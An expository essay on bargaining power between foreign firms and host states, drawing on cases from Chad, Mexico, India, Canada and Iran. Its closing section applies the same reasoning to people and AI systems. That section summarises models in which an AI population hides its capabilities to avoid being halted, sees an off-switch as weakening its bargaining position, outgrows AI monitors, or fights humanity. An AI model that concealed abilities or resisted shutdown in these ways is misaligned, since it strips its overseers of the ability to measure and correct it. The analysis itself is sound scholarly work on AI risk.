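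Chad could hold out for a while. Money released from London went to commercial banks inside Chad, where the government could get at it, because the Bank had conceded this in the original deal. Chad also brought home $36 million from the abolished fund. In April 2006, shortly after rebels attacked the capital, the oil minister threatened to stop production within three days unless the Bank lifted the freeze or the companies paid the government $125 million directly.

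The Bank agreed to looser terms within weeks, even though Chad's threat to stop production seems fairly weak. Chad produced about 170,000 barrels a day, roughly 0.2% of world supply, and stopping would have cost the government half its revenue. Arbogast argues that Déby could not have counted on winning such a contest.

Gould and Winters attribute this to pressure from the United States and France, two of the governments that own the Bank. American companies held 65% of the oil project, Chad mattered to American counter-terrorism policy, and France was a long-standing ally of the Déby government. Neither country wanted the rebels to win. Déby's weakness became an advantage, because a freeze that brought down his government would have hurt the Bank's backers. Vernon's theory does not account for this. The Bank still had the legal right and the practical means to withhold the money, but it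 gave way because the consequences of doing so had become too serious.

Observers disagree about how much the Bank conceded. In the agreement of July 2006, Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on priority sectors, a much larger sum than the old share of royalties and dividends alone, so Arbogast thinks the deal restored the essence of the original plan. Gould and Winters call the concessions devastating, because the fund for future generations was gone and oil money could now pay for soldiers and police. Later events support their view. Chad missed the 70% target by a wide margin, and the Bank couldn't enforce it. In return for that promise, the Bank had given up its power to freeze the oil money, and the agreement had reclassified most of the revenue so that it went to Chad automatically, with few restrictions.

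#### The remaining debt

In February 2008 several thousand rebels reached the gates of the presidential palace before government forces drove them back. Within a month Déby had taken the power to approve the budget by decree, bypassing both the Collège and the Bank. The Bank suspended lending again but this time had no account to freeze. That August it persuaded Chad to repay its outstanding loans early, and in September Chad paid $65.7 million, about 3% of the government's income for the year. The European Investment Bank, which had also lent money for the pipeline and tried to hold Chad to its conditions, accepted early repayment in 2010.

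The programme did some good but failed in its main aims. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that Chad spent more on the priority sectors than it probably would have without the Bank, though much of the money was wasted. Every major measure of the quality of government got worse between 2000 and 2007, and annual military spending rose from about $14 million in 2000 to $315 million in 2009.

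#### What happened to the oil companies

The companies had sunk far more money into Chad than the Bank had, yet they seem to have fared better. Arbogast suggests that the Bank's scheme protected them by accident. The London account held money that already belonged to Chad, so Déby fought the Bank for it before asking the companies for more. According to Arbogast, the companies got through the period of record prices without a major change to their taxes or contracts.

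That is too favourable, at least for Exxon's two partners, Chevron and the Malaysian state oil company Petronas, which had joined the project in 1999 after Shell and Elf pulled out. According to GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*, Déby ordered both to leave Chad in 2006, accusing them of not paying taxes, which they denied. They stayed, but Gould and Winters report that they accepted a higher tax rate, which brought Chad an additional $450 million. That is nearly seven times what Chad later repaid to the Bank.

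Both companies knew that Chinese firms were willing to take their place. Chad had restored diplomatic relations with Beijing, and in January 2007 the China National Petroleum Company bought exploration rights in another part of the country. The International Crisis Group believes that fear of Chinese competition also led the oil companies to side with Chad when it wanted to sell some of its oil itself, against the wishes of the European lenders. Chad's walk-away payoff had risen because Chinese firms were now willing to run an oilfield for it, even though it had not learned to run one on its own.

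## When did foreign firms keep or gain bargaining power?

Jenkins (1986), in *Reexamining the “obsolescing bargain”*, objected to the claim in some of the literature on mines and oilfields that power shifts almost inevitably to the host state. Other researchers were also finding foreign companies, mostly manufacturers, that had kept or gained bargaining power.

### Kobrin's test on manufacturers

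Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Kobrin started with 203 companies about as large as those in the Fortune 500, each making at least a fifth of its sales abroad, then removed oil and mining companies, conglomerates, and companies in industries that mainly export, such as aircraft. Of the 162 companies left, 139 appeared to have factories in developing countries.

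The measure of bargaining success was the share of each subsidiary that its American parent owned. Many governments at the time wanted foreign firms to take local partners, and many firms did so reluctantly. In a survey Kobrin cites, 57% of respondents gave government pressure as a reason for joint ventures in developing countries, compared with 17% in developed ones.

Ownership cannot exceed 100%, so a company that barely managed to keep full ownership looks the same in the data as one that could have demanded much more. Attendance at a sold-out stadium likewise doesn't show how many people wanted tickets. Kobrin therefore used a Tobit model, a statistical method for data with such a ceiling.

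Bargaining power helped explain who owned what, as it had in mining, but Kobrin found no built-in tendency for manufacturers to lose it. Power could shift to the state where the technology was mature and the industry was not very integrated across borders. Where technology kept changing and companies were spreading production over several countries, firms' bargaining power declined very slowly and could even grow.

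Changing technology protects a foreign firm because a government that has learned to run the current production line will still need the firm for the next one. Integration protects it because a plant may be worth little outside the company's network. If a factory makes gearboxes for cars that the parent company assembles elsewhere, a government that seizes the factory is taking it from the only buyer of its gearboxes.

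A foreign firm's ownership share is an imperfect measure of how well it bargained. A 60% stake is a poor result for a firm that wanted 100% when the state would have settled for half, but a good one for a firm that wanted 66% when the state wanted to hold it to 40%. A firm may also give up something else to keep its shares. IBM won full ownership of a computer factory in Mexico in 1985 after promising to invest far more than it had planned. Some subsidiaries may have kept a high share simply because they arrived early. Most foreign food companies in Mexico were there before a 1973 law limited foreigners to 49% of most new ventures.

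A third of the subsidiaries were in Brazil or Mexico, but allowing for this barely changed Kobrin's results. A more serious weakness is that the study compared industries and countries, whereas firms' bargaining power erodes over time. The study is good evidence that technology and integration are associated with higher foreign ownership, but weaker evidence about how any one bargain developed.

The same forces can help oil companies. Kobrin notes that they regained some bargaining power when production moved into deep water and when old fields needed more complex methods to keep producing. Vernon had written in 1971 that firms recovered their early advantages when an industry's technology became more demanding or its efficient scale grew.

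### Carmakers in Mexico

Carmaking began in Mexico in 1962, after the government required companies that sold cars there to use a minimum share of local parts. Bennett and Sharpe (1979) studied the negotiations that followed in *Agenda Setting And Bargaining Power*. According to a summary by Eden and colleagues, the state was strongest when the companies were trying to get in, because they wanted Mexican customers and the state controlled access to them. The companies gained power once they were part of the Mexican economy.

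Haggard, in *The Political Economy of Foreign Direct Investment in Latin America*, explains why manufacturers often gain bargaining power after they enter a country. A carmaker trying to enter a large market usually competes with others. It has no local customers or suppliers to argue for it, and domestic firms may see it as a threat. After some years, it has dealers, suppliers, joint-venture partners and drivers who like its cars, all of whom would suffer if the government drove it out.

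Mexico's own policy gave the foreign carmakers more allies. The government reserved parts manufacturing for majority Mexican-owned firms, and this industry grew fast. According to Haggard, the parts makers had done little to seek protection and gained a political voice only later. By then they depended on orders from the foreign carmakers.

Buying technology also put the state at a disadvantage. A buyer needs to understand a technology to bargain well over it, but that understanding is much of what the seller is offering. And a state that demands too much may lose access to the next version.

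Mexico still won some important concessions. From 1969 it made carmakers export enough to offset part of what they imported, and a decree in June 1977 raised the requirement sharply, according to *Transnational Corporations, Export Promotion Policies, and U.S.-Mexican Automotive Trade*. Bennett and Sharpe argued that Mexico would have failed if the companies had resisted together. Haggard considers this a weak argument for the companies' power, since they wanted different things and did not resist together. It would be a mistake to treat rival firms as one party wherever the state can play them off against each other.

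New competitors can also unsettle a firm that has become an insider. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had dominated the Canadian car industry since the 1920s, and a 1965 trade agreement with the United States formalised their position. Honda, Toyota and Hyundai set up plants in Canada in the mid-1980s. *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (Eden and Molot, 2002) follows nine policy decisions in the industry and describes a three-way contest in which the established firms and the newcomers each sought favourable treatment from the government.

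### India's ownership rules

India is a mixed case. A 1973 law required most foreign companies to reduce their stakes in Indian subsidiaries to 40%. *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory* (Vachani, 1995) followed individual companies over time and found that the obsolescing bargain did take effect, even though the companies were manufacturers. American companies kept a smaller proportion of their original ownership than British and other European ones.

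According to Eden and Molot, companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better able to resist government pressure. This is partly because Indian officials had already decided which firms the country most needed to keep, and the law let companies with advanced technology or large exports retain more than 40% ownership.

Vachani distinguishes the ownership share a firm has at a given time from the proportion of its original share that it keeps. Some factors that earlier studies had linked to a high share had less effect, or a different one, on how much of its original share a firm kept. This is a reason for caution about Kobrin's comparison, which measured the share at a given time.

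### Canada's National Energy Program

Around 1980, foreigners controlled 17 of the 25 largest oil and gas companies in Canada, including the top six, according to *Canada's National Energy Program*. In October 1980 Pierre Trudeau's government announced the National Energy Program, which aimed to make the industry at least half Canadian-owned by 1990.

Chastko's *Optimism, Fear, and Free Trade* describes the terms of Canada's National Energy Program. A new tax took 8% of companies' operating revenue and allowed no deduction for exploration costs. Exploration grants replaced older tax breaks, and their size depended on who owned the company. In the Arctic and offshore, any company could get 25% of its costs back, but one that was about three-quarters Canadian-owned could get 80%. The state oil company, Petro-Canada, also automatically received a quarter share of projects on Crown land.

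Foreign oil companies could not move their wells out of Canada, but they responded to the country's national energy programme by cutting budgets, delaying projects and sending drilling rigs to the United States, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Canada's new national energy program on oil and gas*. The number of wells drilled in western Canada fell by 22% in 1981, though *Oil and Gas Developments in Western Canada in 1981* attributes the drop to a recession and a world oil surplus as well as the programme.

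The U.S. government also helped the companies. Within two weeks of the announcement, American officials expressed "shock and disappointment" to their Canadian counterparts, according to a note to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Canada to the Department of State* (1981). Canada's finance minister replied that his country had reserved the right to take such measures when it signed an international declaration on the equal treatment of investors. In July 1981, a U.S. House subcommittee unanimously approved a bill to bar Canadians for nine months from buying more than 5% of any American energy company, according to Multinational Monitor's *Canadian Takeovers of U.S. Corporations Bring Reprisals* (1981).

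Some of the opposition most useful to the foreign companies came from within Canada. The government had counted on support from the country's many small oil companies, but they turned against the programme. Jenkins argues that lobbying alongside them made the foreign companies' complaints look more legitimate.

Parliament ended the main parts of the programme in March 1985. Eden and colleagues, summarising Jenkins, credit the foreign companies with defeating it. Chastko's account points to the oil price. The government had expected oil to reach $67 a barrel by 1990, but prices began to fall in early 1982. By 1983 the grants had cost $1 billion more than planned. Dome Petroleum, a Canadian company that had borrowed heavily to buy out an American-held firm, owed $6.3 billion, and the government feared that its collapse could bring down the banking system. The fall in prices would have damaged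 the programme even if no rigs had left, so pressure from the companies probably explains only part of its defeat.

The government also achieved much of what it wanted on ownership. Canadians' share of the industry rose from 36% in 1978 to 47% by early 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Ottawa perked up energy*. Several American companies had sold up because of the programme, and the new Conservative government did not intend to reverse this. The foreign companies that stayed got lower taxes and an end to most of the discrimination against them. A free-trade agreement in 1988 limited Canada's ability to discriminate against American energy companies again.

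### Iran's unsold oil

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, couldn't take its main assets out of Iran. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, the company lost its wells, its pipelines and the world's largest refinery, at Abadan. It had no rigs worth moving and could offer no future investment that Iran was eager to have.

However, Iran needed tankers and buyers to make money from the oil. A few Western companies dominated the tanker fleet and the refining and sale of oil outside North America and the Soviet bloc. They boycotted Iranian oil and replaced it by pumping more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone else who bought it. In 1952 the tanker *Rose Mary* stopped at Aden, then under British rule, and a court there awarded its cargo to Anglo-Iranian. Courts in Italy and Japan rejected similar claims, but few buyers took the risk. Iran's production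 fell from over 600,000 barrels a day in 1950 to less than 50,000 in 1952.

In August 1953 a coup backed by the American and British intelligence services overthrew Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. The following year a consortium of Western companies took over running the oil industry and agreed to share the profits equally with Iran, which kept formal ownership. Anglo-Iranian lost its monopoly but received 40% of the consortium, which left it far better off than if it had only lost its property.

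For two years before the coup, Iran had physical control of some of the world's richest oilfields but earned very little from them. The coup makes it impossible to know what the boycott alone would eventually have achieved.

### Treaties and arbitration

Britain had also taken Iran to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in July 1952 that it had no jurisdiction. The court held that the company's concession was a contract between a government and a foreign firm, not a treaty between Iran and Britain.

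Investment treaties were one answer to this problem. In these treaties, two governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for any expropriated property. Most let an investor bring a claim, usually before three arbitrators, without asking its own government to take up the case. If the investor wins, the tribunal orders the state to pay. More than 150 countries have agreed to treat the financial awards of the World Bank's arbitration centre like final judgments of their own courts.

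If a state still refuses to pay, the investor can look for the state's commercial property abroad, where the state may be unable to protect it. In 2016 a tribunal ordered Venezuela to pay about $1.2 billion to Crystallex, a Canadian company that had lost its rights to a gold mine there. American courts then allowed Crystallex to pursue shares in the parent company of Citgo, a large American refiner that belonged to Venezuela's state oil company.

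*Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining* (Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula, 2024) draws on earlier work that describes bargaining between multinationals and states as having two levels. Governments first agree on general rules, which then limit what a state can do to a particular firm. Governments can renegotiate these rules too. Between 2007 and 2012, Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela withdrew from the World Bank's centre for settling investment disputes, although many treaties keep protecting existing investments for years after a state leaves them.

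Enforcement also makes the first negotiation matter more, because a government that signs a poor contract when it is desperate for investment can no longer count on improving the terms once the firm has built its facilities.

### Bargaining without a fixed direction

By the early 2000s, many scholars of international business thought the obsolescing bargain was no longer a useful idea. Governments were competing to attract foreign companies. *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?* (Wint, 2005) cites United Nations figures showing that 95% of the changes governments made to their investment rules between 1991 and 2002 made those rules more liberal. That figure counts all changes equally, however important they were, and a government can welcome new investors while demanding more from the ones it already has.

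Eden and colleagues keep Vernon's account of where bargaining power comes from but drop the prediction that it moves towards the state. In their version, firms and governments bargain repeatedly over taxes, trade rules and other policies. Each result depends on what each side wants, what it has that the other needs, and constraints such as treaties, earlier contracts and pressure from voters. The obsolescing bargain is one possible outcome, and they think it is rare.

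The word "rare" fits manufacturing better than oil. Vernon predicted in 1998 that the calm of the 1990s would not last, and Eden and colleagues themselves mention new disputes in Russia and Venezuela. Within a few years, both states had taken control of large foreign oil projects.

A theory in which power can move either way is also harder to prove wrong. If a firm does well, an analyst can always conclude afterwards that it had more power. Haggard warns against the related mistake of assuming that a party with strong resources will get what it wants. The revised theory is useful only if analysts can use it to identify, before bargaining starts, which facts would favour each side.

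### What decides the direction

The cases suggest that a foreign firm's bargaining power depends on five things: whether the firm can move its assets, whether its technology keeps changing, who controls something else the project needs, how much the local economy depends on the firm, and who enforces the contract. Each affects what each side would get if they stopped working together.

The table below returns to the mine that yields 150, after the state has learned to run it. The first row repeats the earlier result, and each later row changes one thing, using invented amounts. The two sides still split the gain equally.

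| Change | Firm's walk-away payoff | State's walk-away payoff | Firm gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 90 | 40 | 110 |
| The firm can take away equipment worth 30 to either side | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| The state can run only an outdated version of the mine | 20 | 40 | 65 | 85 |
| The firm's allies control the only route to buyers | 20 | 0 | 85 | 65 |
| Local suppliers would lose 30 if the firm left | 20 | 60 | 55 | 95 |
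| A tribunal would make the state pay the firm 60 for the mine | 80 | 30 | 100 | 50 |

Compensation has a particularly large effect because it raises the firm's walk-away payoff and lowers the state's by the same amount. A payment of 60 improves the firm's result by the full 60, while a loss of 30 to local suppliers improves it by only 15. In the last row, the firm gets back the 100 it spent on the mine without going to the tribunal, as long as the state believes the firm could collect.

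None of these advantages is permanent. Moving assets is costly if the new location is worse. Finding a barrel of oil cost multinationals an average of $5.52 in Canada and $9.76 in the United States, according to an estimate in The Christian Science Monitor. They therefore had good reason to return once Canada improved its terms. Drilling in Canada rose by about 23% in 1985.

A technological lead gives a foreign firm bargaining power only while the firm stays ahead of local competitors. Haggard cites research showing that Brazil's policies produced local firms even in high-technology industries, where a host state should be at its weakest. Host states can also become less dependent on foreign firms. Latin American governments had once needed multinationals to supply capital, technology and other services together, but in the 1970s they borrowed from foreign banks to finance local companies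 and bought the technology and services separately.

A firm that has lost everything else, as Anglo-Iranian had, can still have bargaining power if it controls something the host country needs, such as tankers or access to buyers. But such a chokepoint can disappear. By the early 1970s, smaller oil companies and state-owned refiners were competing for crude oil, so the large Western companies had much less power to keep a nationalised producer out of the market. Iraq nationalised its main oilfields in 1972 and was able to sell the oil.

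## Does the comparison carry over to bargaining between people and AI systems?

People and AI systems don't bargain through ministers, lawyers and contracts as firms and host states do, but the logic of walk-away payoffs doesn't require such talks. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) lists three conditions it does require: the two sides can want different things, each can affect what the other gets, and the division between them depends on what each would have if they stopped cooperating. An AI system can "want" something in this sense without any inner life, as long as it reliably acts as if it were pursuing a goal.

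People could resemble either the host state or the foreign investor, and the two possibilities lead to opposite forecasts.

### People as the host state

People own the sites and the power supply, much as a state owns its ore, while AI systems bring technology that people want. Once an AI system has designed a drug or written a program, people have the result and the system can't take it back. The chips it runs on also stay where their owners can reach them. If bargaining with AI systems followed the same pattern as mining, power would then shift towards people.

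Kobrin's evidence from manufacturing is a reason not to count on that, since changing technology helped foreign firms keep their bargaining power. AI is an extreme case of changing technology, and people who own what last year's system produced would still need access to next year's system.

Vernon's host states also learned to do the work, whereas people who hand their work to AI may forget how. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) models a country that buys such work from foreign AI suppliers. As its own people do less of the work, they become less able to do it, so the country has a worse fallback when the contract comes up for renewal, and the supplier can charge more. This happens only if the supplier has some bargaining power and doing the work at home would be cheaper than switching to another foreign supplier. The sellers in this model are companies, but people's fallback against an AI system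 could weaken in the same way.

With the roles assigned this way, the comparison predicts that people gain leverage from work AI has already done and lose it as they come to depend on its next version.

### People as the investor

People can also be compared to the mining company, because they pay for the chips, factories and power stations that AI systems gradually learn to run. People would then have the most leverage before they build. Like Vernon's firms, they would lose some of it when they spend the money and more as AI systems learn to do without them.

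Money spent on a data centre is less firmly sunk than money spent on a mine, because the owner can replace one AI model with another. The comparison works best if AI systems act together, or if all the capable ones would behave alike.

The comparison also assumes that AI systems would exploit a partner's sunk cost. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, using a game in which a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer. Doing so raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else has any use for it. If the buyer names the price afterwards, it can offer almost nothing and the seller will still accept. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play the game, telling each to maximise its own side's profit. Without a contract, no seller adapted the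 product. In a separate test, they told buyers that the seller had already adapted it, and none offered more than $1,000.

In an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, human sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs without a contract. That share was 67.2% when the buyer had an option to buy at a fixed price, even though the buyer could ignore the option and offer less. The same option had no effect on the AI agents, and none of the 288 AI sellers invested under it. All 288 invested when the contract ruled out any other price.

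The AI agents behaved as the theory of the hold-up problem predicts, and more consistently than people do. Removing the instruction to maximise profit didn't change which contracts led to investment. But each pair of agents played only once, so neither side could expect future dealings, which can give both sides a reason to keep a deal that no court enforces.

### Where both castings fail

Unlike a mine or a government, a trained model is a file that can be copied and run in several places at once. If people shut down one data centre, copies of the same system may keep running elsewhere. Copying also helps people, who can restore an earlier version of a system or test a copy under conditions they choose. But they may not be able to play rivals off against each other, as Mexico did successfully with the carmakers, because, as Mohseni notes, copies of one model may bargain as a single party.

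A second difference is that no court has power over both sides. Crystallex could pursue Venezuelan property through American courts, but an AI system has no property, and a court could do little about a system that no human authority could restrain.

People also have an advantage that no mining company had, because developers shape an AI system's goals by training it, while Anaconda could not decide what Allende would want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes giving AI systems the goal of preserving people's power. It includes a proof that, in a simple case with one person, a system with this goal does best to commit itself to what it would have done anyway. If such training worked perfectly, people would hardly need leverage, but developers can't yet be sure what goals a system has learned, so leverage still matters as protection against mistakes.

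### Mohseni's model

Mohseni's model includes both leverage and goals. There is one unit of resources, of which people get a share x and the AI population gets the rest. Five other quantities matter most:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | Capability: how much the AI population achieves towards its own goals with one unit of resources |
| θ | Independence: the share of its full output it could still produce without any human contribution |
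| γ | The output it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output |
| α | Alignment: the weight its goals give to people's payoff, from 0 to 1 |
| p | Its bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |

The test is whether people end up better off than they were before AI. Before AI, people had all the resources but used them less productively. If AI makes the resources people hold five times as productive, they need only a fifth of the total to be as well off as before. The baseline share is then 0.2.

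People also need a certain share, the upkeep share, to keep doing the work the AI population depends on, such as maintaining power lines. If they get less, AI output drops to the fraction θ.

If bargaining fails, people could lose some of what they had before AI, for instance if AI systems took over land or energy. Both sides could therefore accept a peaceful agreement that leaves people better off than a breakdown would, but worse off than if AI had never existed.

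### What people can get in exchange for their work

Suppose that the AI population gives people's welfare no weight at all (α = 0) and that people can't damage it. It then gives them resources only as payment for their contribution. Without them it would produce θκ, and with them it produces (1 − x)κ, so it gains from the deal only if x is below 1 − θ. Mohseni's Proposition 1 says that an agreement can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

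θ < 1 − the larger of the baseline share and the upkeep share.

If the baseline share is 0.2 and the upkeep share is smaller, exchange can protect people only while θ is below 0.8. At θ = 0.5, any share between 0.2 and 0.5 benefits both sides. At θ = 0.85, the AI population would give people at most 0.15, which is less than the baseline of 0.2.

Capability, κ, doesn't appear in the condition. If κ grows tenfold, the AI population's output grows tenfold whether or not people help, so people's contribution is still worth the same fraction of that output. A very capable AI population that depended on people could therefore still have reason to pay them well.

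The condition only says that a good deal exists. Proposition 2 says what happens when the AI population has nearly all the bargaining power. As p approaches 1, people's payoff approaches

the larger of (their payoff if bargaining fails) and (their payoff from the upkeep share).

Both can be lower than what people had before AI, even if the AI population depends on people completely. The next table shows how much this matters with a baseline share of 0.2 and an upkeep share of 0.05, assuming that people would lose half of their old payoff if bargaining failed. The last two columns give people's payoff as a percentage of what they had before AI.

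| Independence (θ) | Most the AI population would pay | Equal bargaining power (p = 0.5) | Stronger AI population (p = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 132% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 111% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 92% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 56% | 52% |

With equal bargaining power, people fall below their old level at a θ of about 0.63, well before the limit of 0.8. Against the stronger AI population, they are below it from the start. So being needed is not enough to make people better off, just as Chile's need for foreign mining companies did not guarantee Anaconda a good outcome.

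The percentages are sensitive to the assumption that people lose half of what they had if bargaining breaks down. If they lost nothing, they would never accept a deal that left them worse off than before.

### Leverage from being able to do damage

People who contribute nothing may still have leverage if they can impose costs. Proposition 1 also covers this case. The AI population will agree to leave people better off than before AI only if

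baseline share < 1 − θ + γ.

The two kinds of leverage add up. At θ = 0.9, people's contribution justifies a share of up to 0.1, so γ has to supply more than another 0.1. At θ = 1, γ has to supply all of the leverage, and a value of 0.3 is enough. Mohseni doesn't count such an arrangement as mutually beneficial, because the AI population would do better if there were no people and gives them a share only to avoid the damage.

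γ is the fraction of the AI population's potential output that people could destroy, so it may shrink as capability grows. Suppose that potential output, κ, is 10 units and people could destroy 3 of them, which makes γ 0.3. If κ grows tenfold and people can still destroy only 3 units, γ falls to 0.03 and no longer protects them.

That arithmetic applies to damage of a fixed size, such as destroying one building's worth of work. But cutting off a data centre's electricity stops everything it produces, however capable the system inside. If people can switch off the machines behind 30% of all AI output, γ stays at 0.3 however large κ becomes.

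Better AI therefore doesn't necessarily weaken site control. Site control weakens if AI systems move their work to machines that people can't reach, or if people become unwilling to use the switch. More capable systems may well be better at causing either of these, but the model doesn't imply that.

Mohseni sets γ to zero in most of the other results, which assumes that if bargaining fails, the AI population can use all the resources without interference from people. These results therefore describe a world in which site control has already failed. That is far from the situation in 2026, when people can still switch off a great deal.

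### How much alignment would have to replace leverage

Once people contribute nothing and can do no damage, they depend on α. Giving them the baseline share costs the AI population some of its own output, so its goals must give their payoff enough weight to make up for that. Proposition 3 puts a lower bound on the alignment this takes:

α ≥ κ × baseline share ÷ (κ × baseline share + people's payoff before AI).

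People's payoff before AI is about 0.63 in the model's units. With a baseline share of 0.2 and κ = 10, the bound is 2 ÷ 2.63, or about 0.76. With κ = 100, it is 20 ÷ 20.63, or about 0.97. A more capable AI population gives up more of its own output for each unit of resources it leaves to people, so the weight on people's payoff has to be greater.

The bound holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI population has all the bargaining power, the requirement is

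α = κ ÷ (κ + the payoff people would gain per extra unit of resources at the baseline share),

which comes to 0.84 and 0.98 in the same two cases. Any particular value of α depends on the units in which one measures the two payoffs. What doesn't depend on them is that the requirement approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as κ grows and everything else stays the same.

Alignment also has to survive competition between AI systems. Suppose systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. A system that leaves people 20% of its resources then grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, unless someone penalises the selfish system. Mohseni shows that the average penalty has to be at least as large as the share the aligned systems give away. With a 20% share, if monitors catch half of the selfish systems, they must take at least 40% of the resources of each one they catch.

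If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they become less reliable as selfish systems spread, and beyond a tipping point the selfish systems take over.

### Which people would have the leverage

The results so far treat people as one party, as if everyone who supplies chips, power or labour bargained together. Proposition 8 drops this assumption. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI population needs, each supplying group gets only

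what it would get if bargaining failed,

no matter how badly the AI population needs the input. Any group that asked for more would lose the business to another that asked for slightly less. Chad gained from the same kind of competition when Chinese firms offered to replace its Western oil companies.

Dependence therefore protects people only at a chokepoint, and the leverage belongs to whoever controls it, which may not be people in general.

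Mohseni computes an example in which 5% of the population controls everything the AI population depends on. This group stays better off than before AI, even with no alignment, until θ reaches 0.92. To stay better off too, the other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 at θ = 0.5 and 0.96 at θ = 0.9. But Mohseni assumes that the 95% have less bargaining power and would lose more in a breakdown. Without those assumptions, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5, so most of the gap there comes from the assumptions.

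### Why promises are hard to believe when power is shifting

If people see their leverage declining, they could try to trade it for a promise of good treatment later. But the AI population would have to keep that promise at a time when breaking it would have no consequences for them.

In Thomas and Worrall's model, a state keeps its word because it expects future investment. An AI population close to full independence would expect to gain almost nothing more from people, so this incentive would be weak. If both sides knew when the AI population would stop needing people, that date would act like the known last year in the model, and cooperation could break down well before it.

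Mohseni's Proposition 5 describes the choice people would face. There are two periods, and after the first people can halt the development of more capable and independent AI. Halting preserves the first deal, which gives people a payoff of h₁. They will halt if

their payoff from the second deal < h₁.

AI may produce so much more in the second period that some division of the output would leave both sides better off than halting, but people halt anyway because they don't expect to get that division. If the AI population could commit to a division in advance, people would halt only when no such division existed.

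Mohseni considers a case in which AI capability grows from 2 to 100 while people's own productivity more than triples. People would then be as well off with 30% of the resources in the second period as with all of them in the first. An AI population with the other 70% and fifty times the capability would also gain enormously. Yet with α = 0, in 65% of the combinations of later independence and bargaining power that Mohseni tried, people halt even though both sides lose by it.

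Wasteful halts don't decline steadily as alignment (α) increases. The figure rises to 86% at α = 0.8, because people get a much better first deal and so have more to lose. It falls to 43% at α = 0.99, and wasteful halts disappear only at α = 0.998 and above.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies similar reasoning to violent conflict. It begins with the puzzle of why wars happen at all, since there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, as Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war*. If each side has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from fighting. Both should therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4.

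A shift in power can rule out such a settlement. Suppose the two sides divide one unit of resources each year for ten years, and a war would permanently reduce the yearly amount to 0.8 units and give all of it to the winner. The AI side's chance of winning is 50% in the first year and 90% from then on.

- If people fight in the first year, they can expect 10 × 0.4 = 4.
- If they wait, the AI side could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year from fighting, so it will never leave them more than 0.28. Even if they got everything in the first year, their total would be at most 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52.
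- If the AI side gave them 0.45 every year, they would get 4.5 and it would get 5.5. Both would be better off than in a war, but from the second year the AI side would gain by breaking the agreement.

People might therefore attack first, and the AI side, expecting this, might strike even earlier. Goldstein compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of several kinds of conflict that scholars had treated separately. AI could produce such shifts if its abilities improve suddenly or AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

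Some agreements would shift power between the two sides, which makes them harder to reach. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch and a right for AI systems to improve themselves. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and people who permit even limited self-improvement shift some power to the AI system. The two sides also cannot easily settle such a question by drawing lots, because the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it to do so. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* makes this point about two countries that want the same holy site.

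Goldstein limits the argument to AI systems with roughly human levels of power. Systems far stronger than people would have little to fear from a fight and little reason to bargain. The argument also applies only to AI systems that can act together and whose goals conflict with people's.

Acting in time would be difficult too, because people would have to know how capable the AI systems were. Mohseni shows that if people will halt any AI they know to be highly capable, such a system has a reason to hide its abilities whether or not it is aligned. This holds if the downside of hiding is small enough and highly capable systems are not too common. Halting systems based only on their measured capability could therefore make the measurements worthless.

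### What Mohseni proves and what Mohseni assumes

The propositions follow from the model, but the model can't show that people will lose their leverage. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent, people can do less harm to it relative to its output, a breakdown would hurt people more, and the AI population gains bargaining power.

The assumption about independence matters most. It would be true if AI could do all the work people do and robots could run the whole supply chain for chips, but it could be false if the economy kept creating new tasks that only people could do. An AI system can also excel at mathematics and still need a human electrician. Since κ plays no part in the condition for exchange, evidence that AI is getting smarter does not by itself show that people are losing this kind of leverage.

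The claim that people would need nearly perfect alignment depends on a further assumption, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what that unit is worth to people at the baseline share. A system that wanted to compute as many digits of pi as possible might fit this description, but one that wanted to run a single factory well would not.

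Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values to test how much it matters whether the value of AI goals grows with capability. If it did, 42% of the combinations required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999, and if it didn't, none did. In both versions, exchange alone kept people better off than before AI in 37% of the combinations. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

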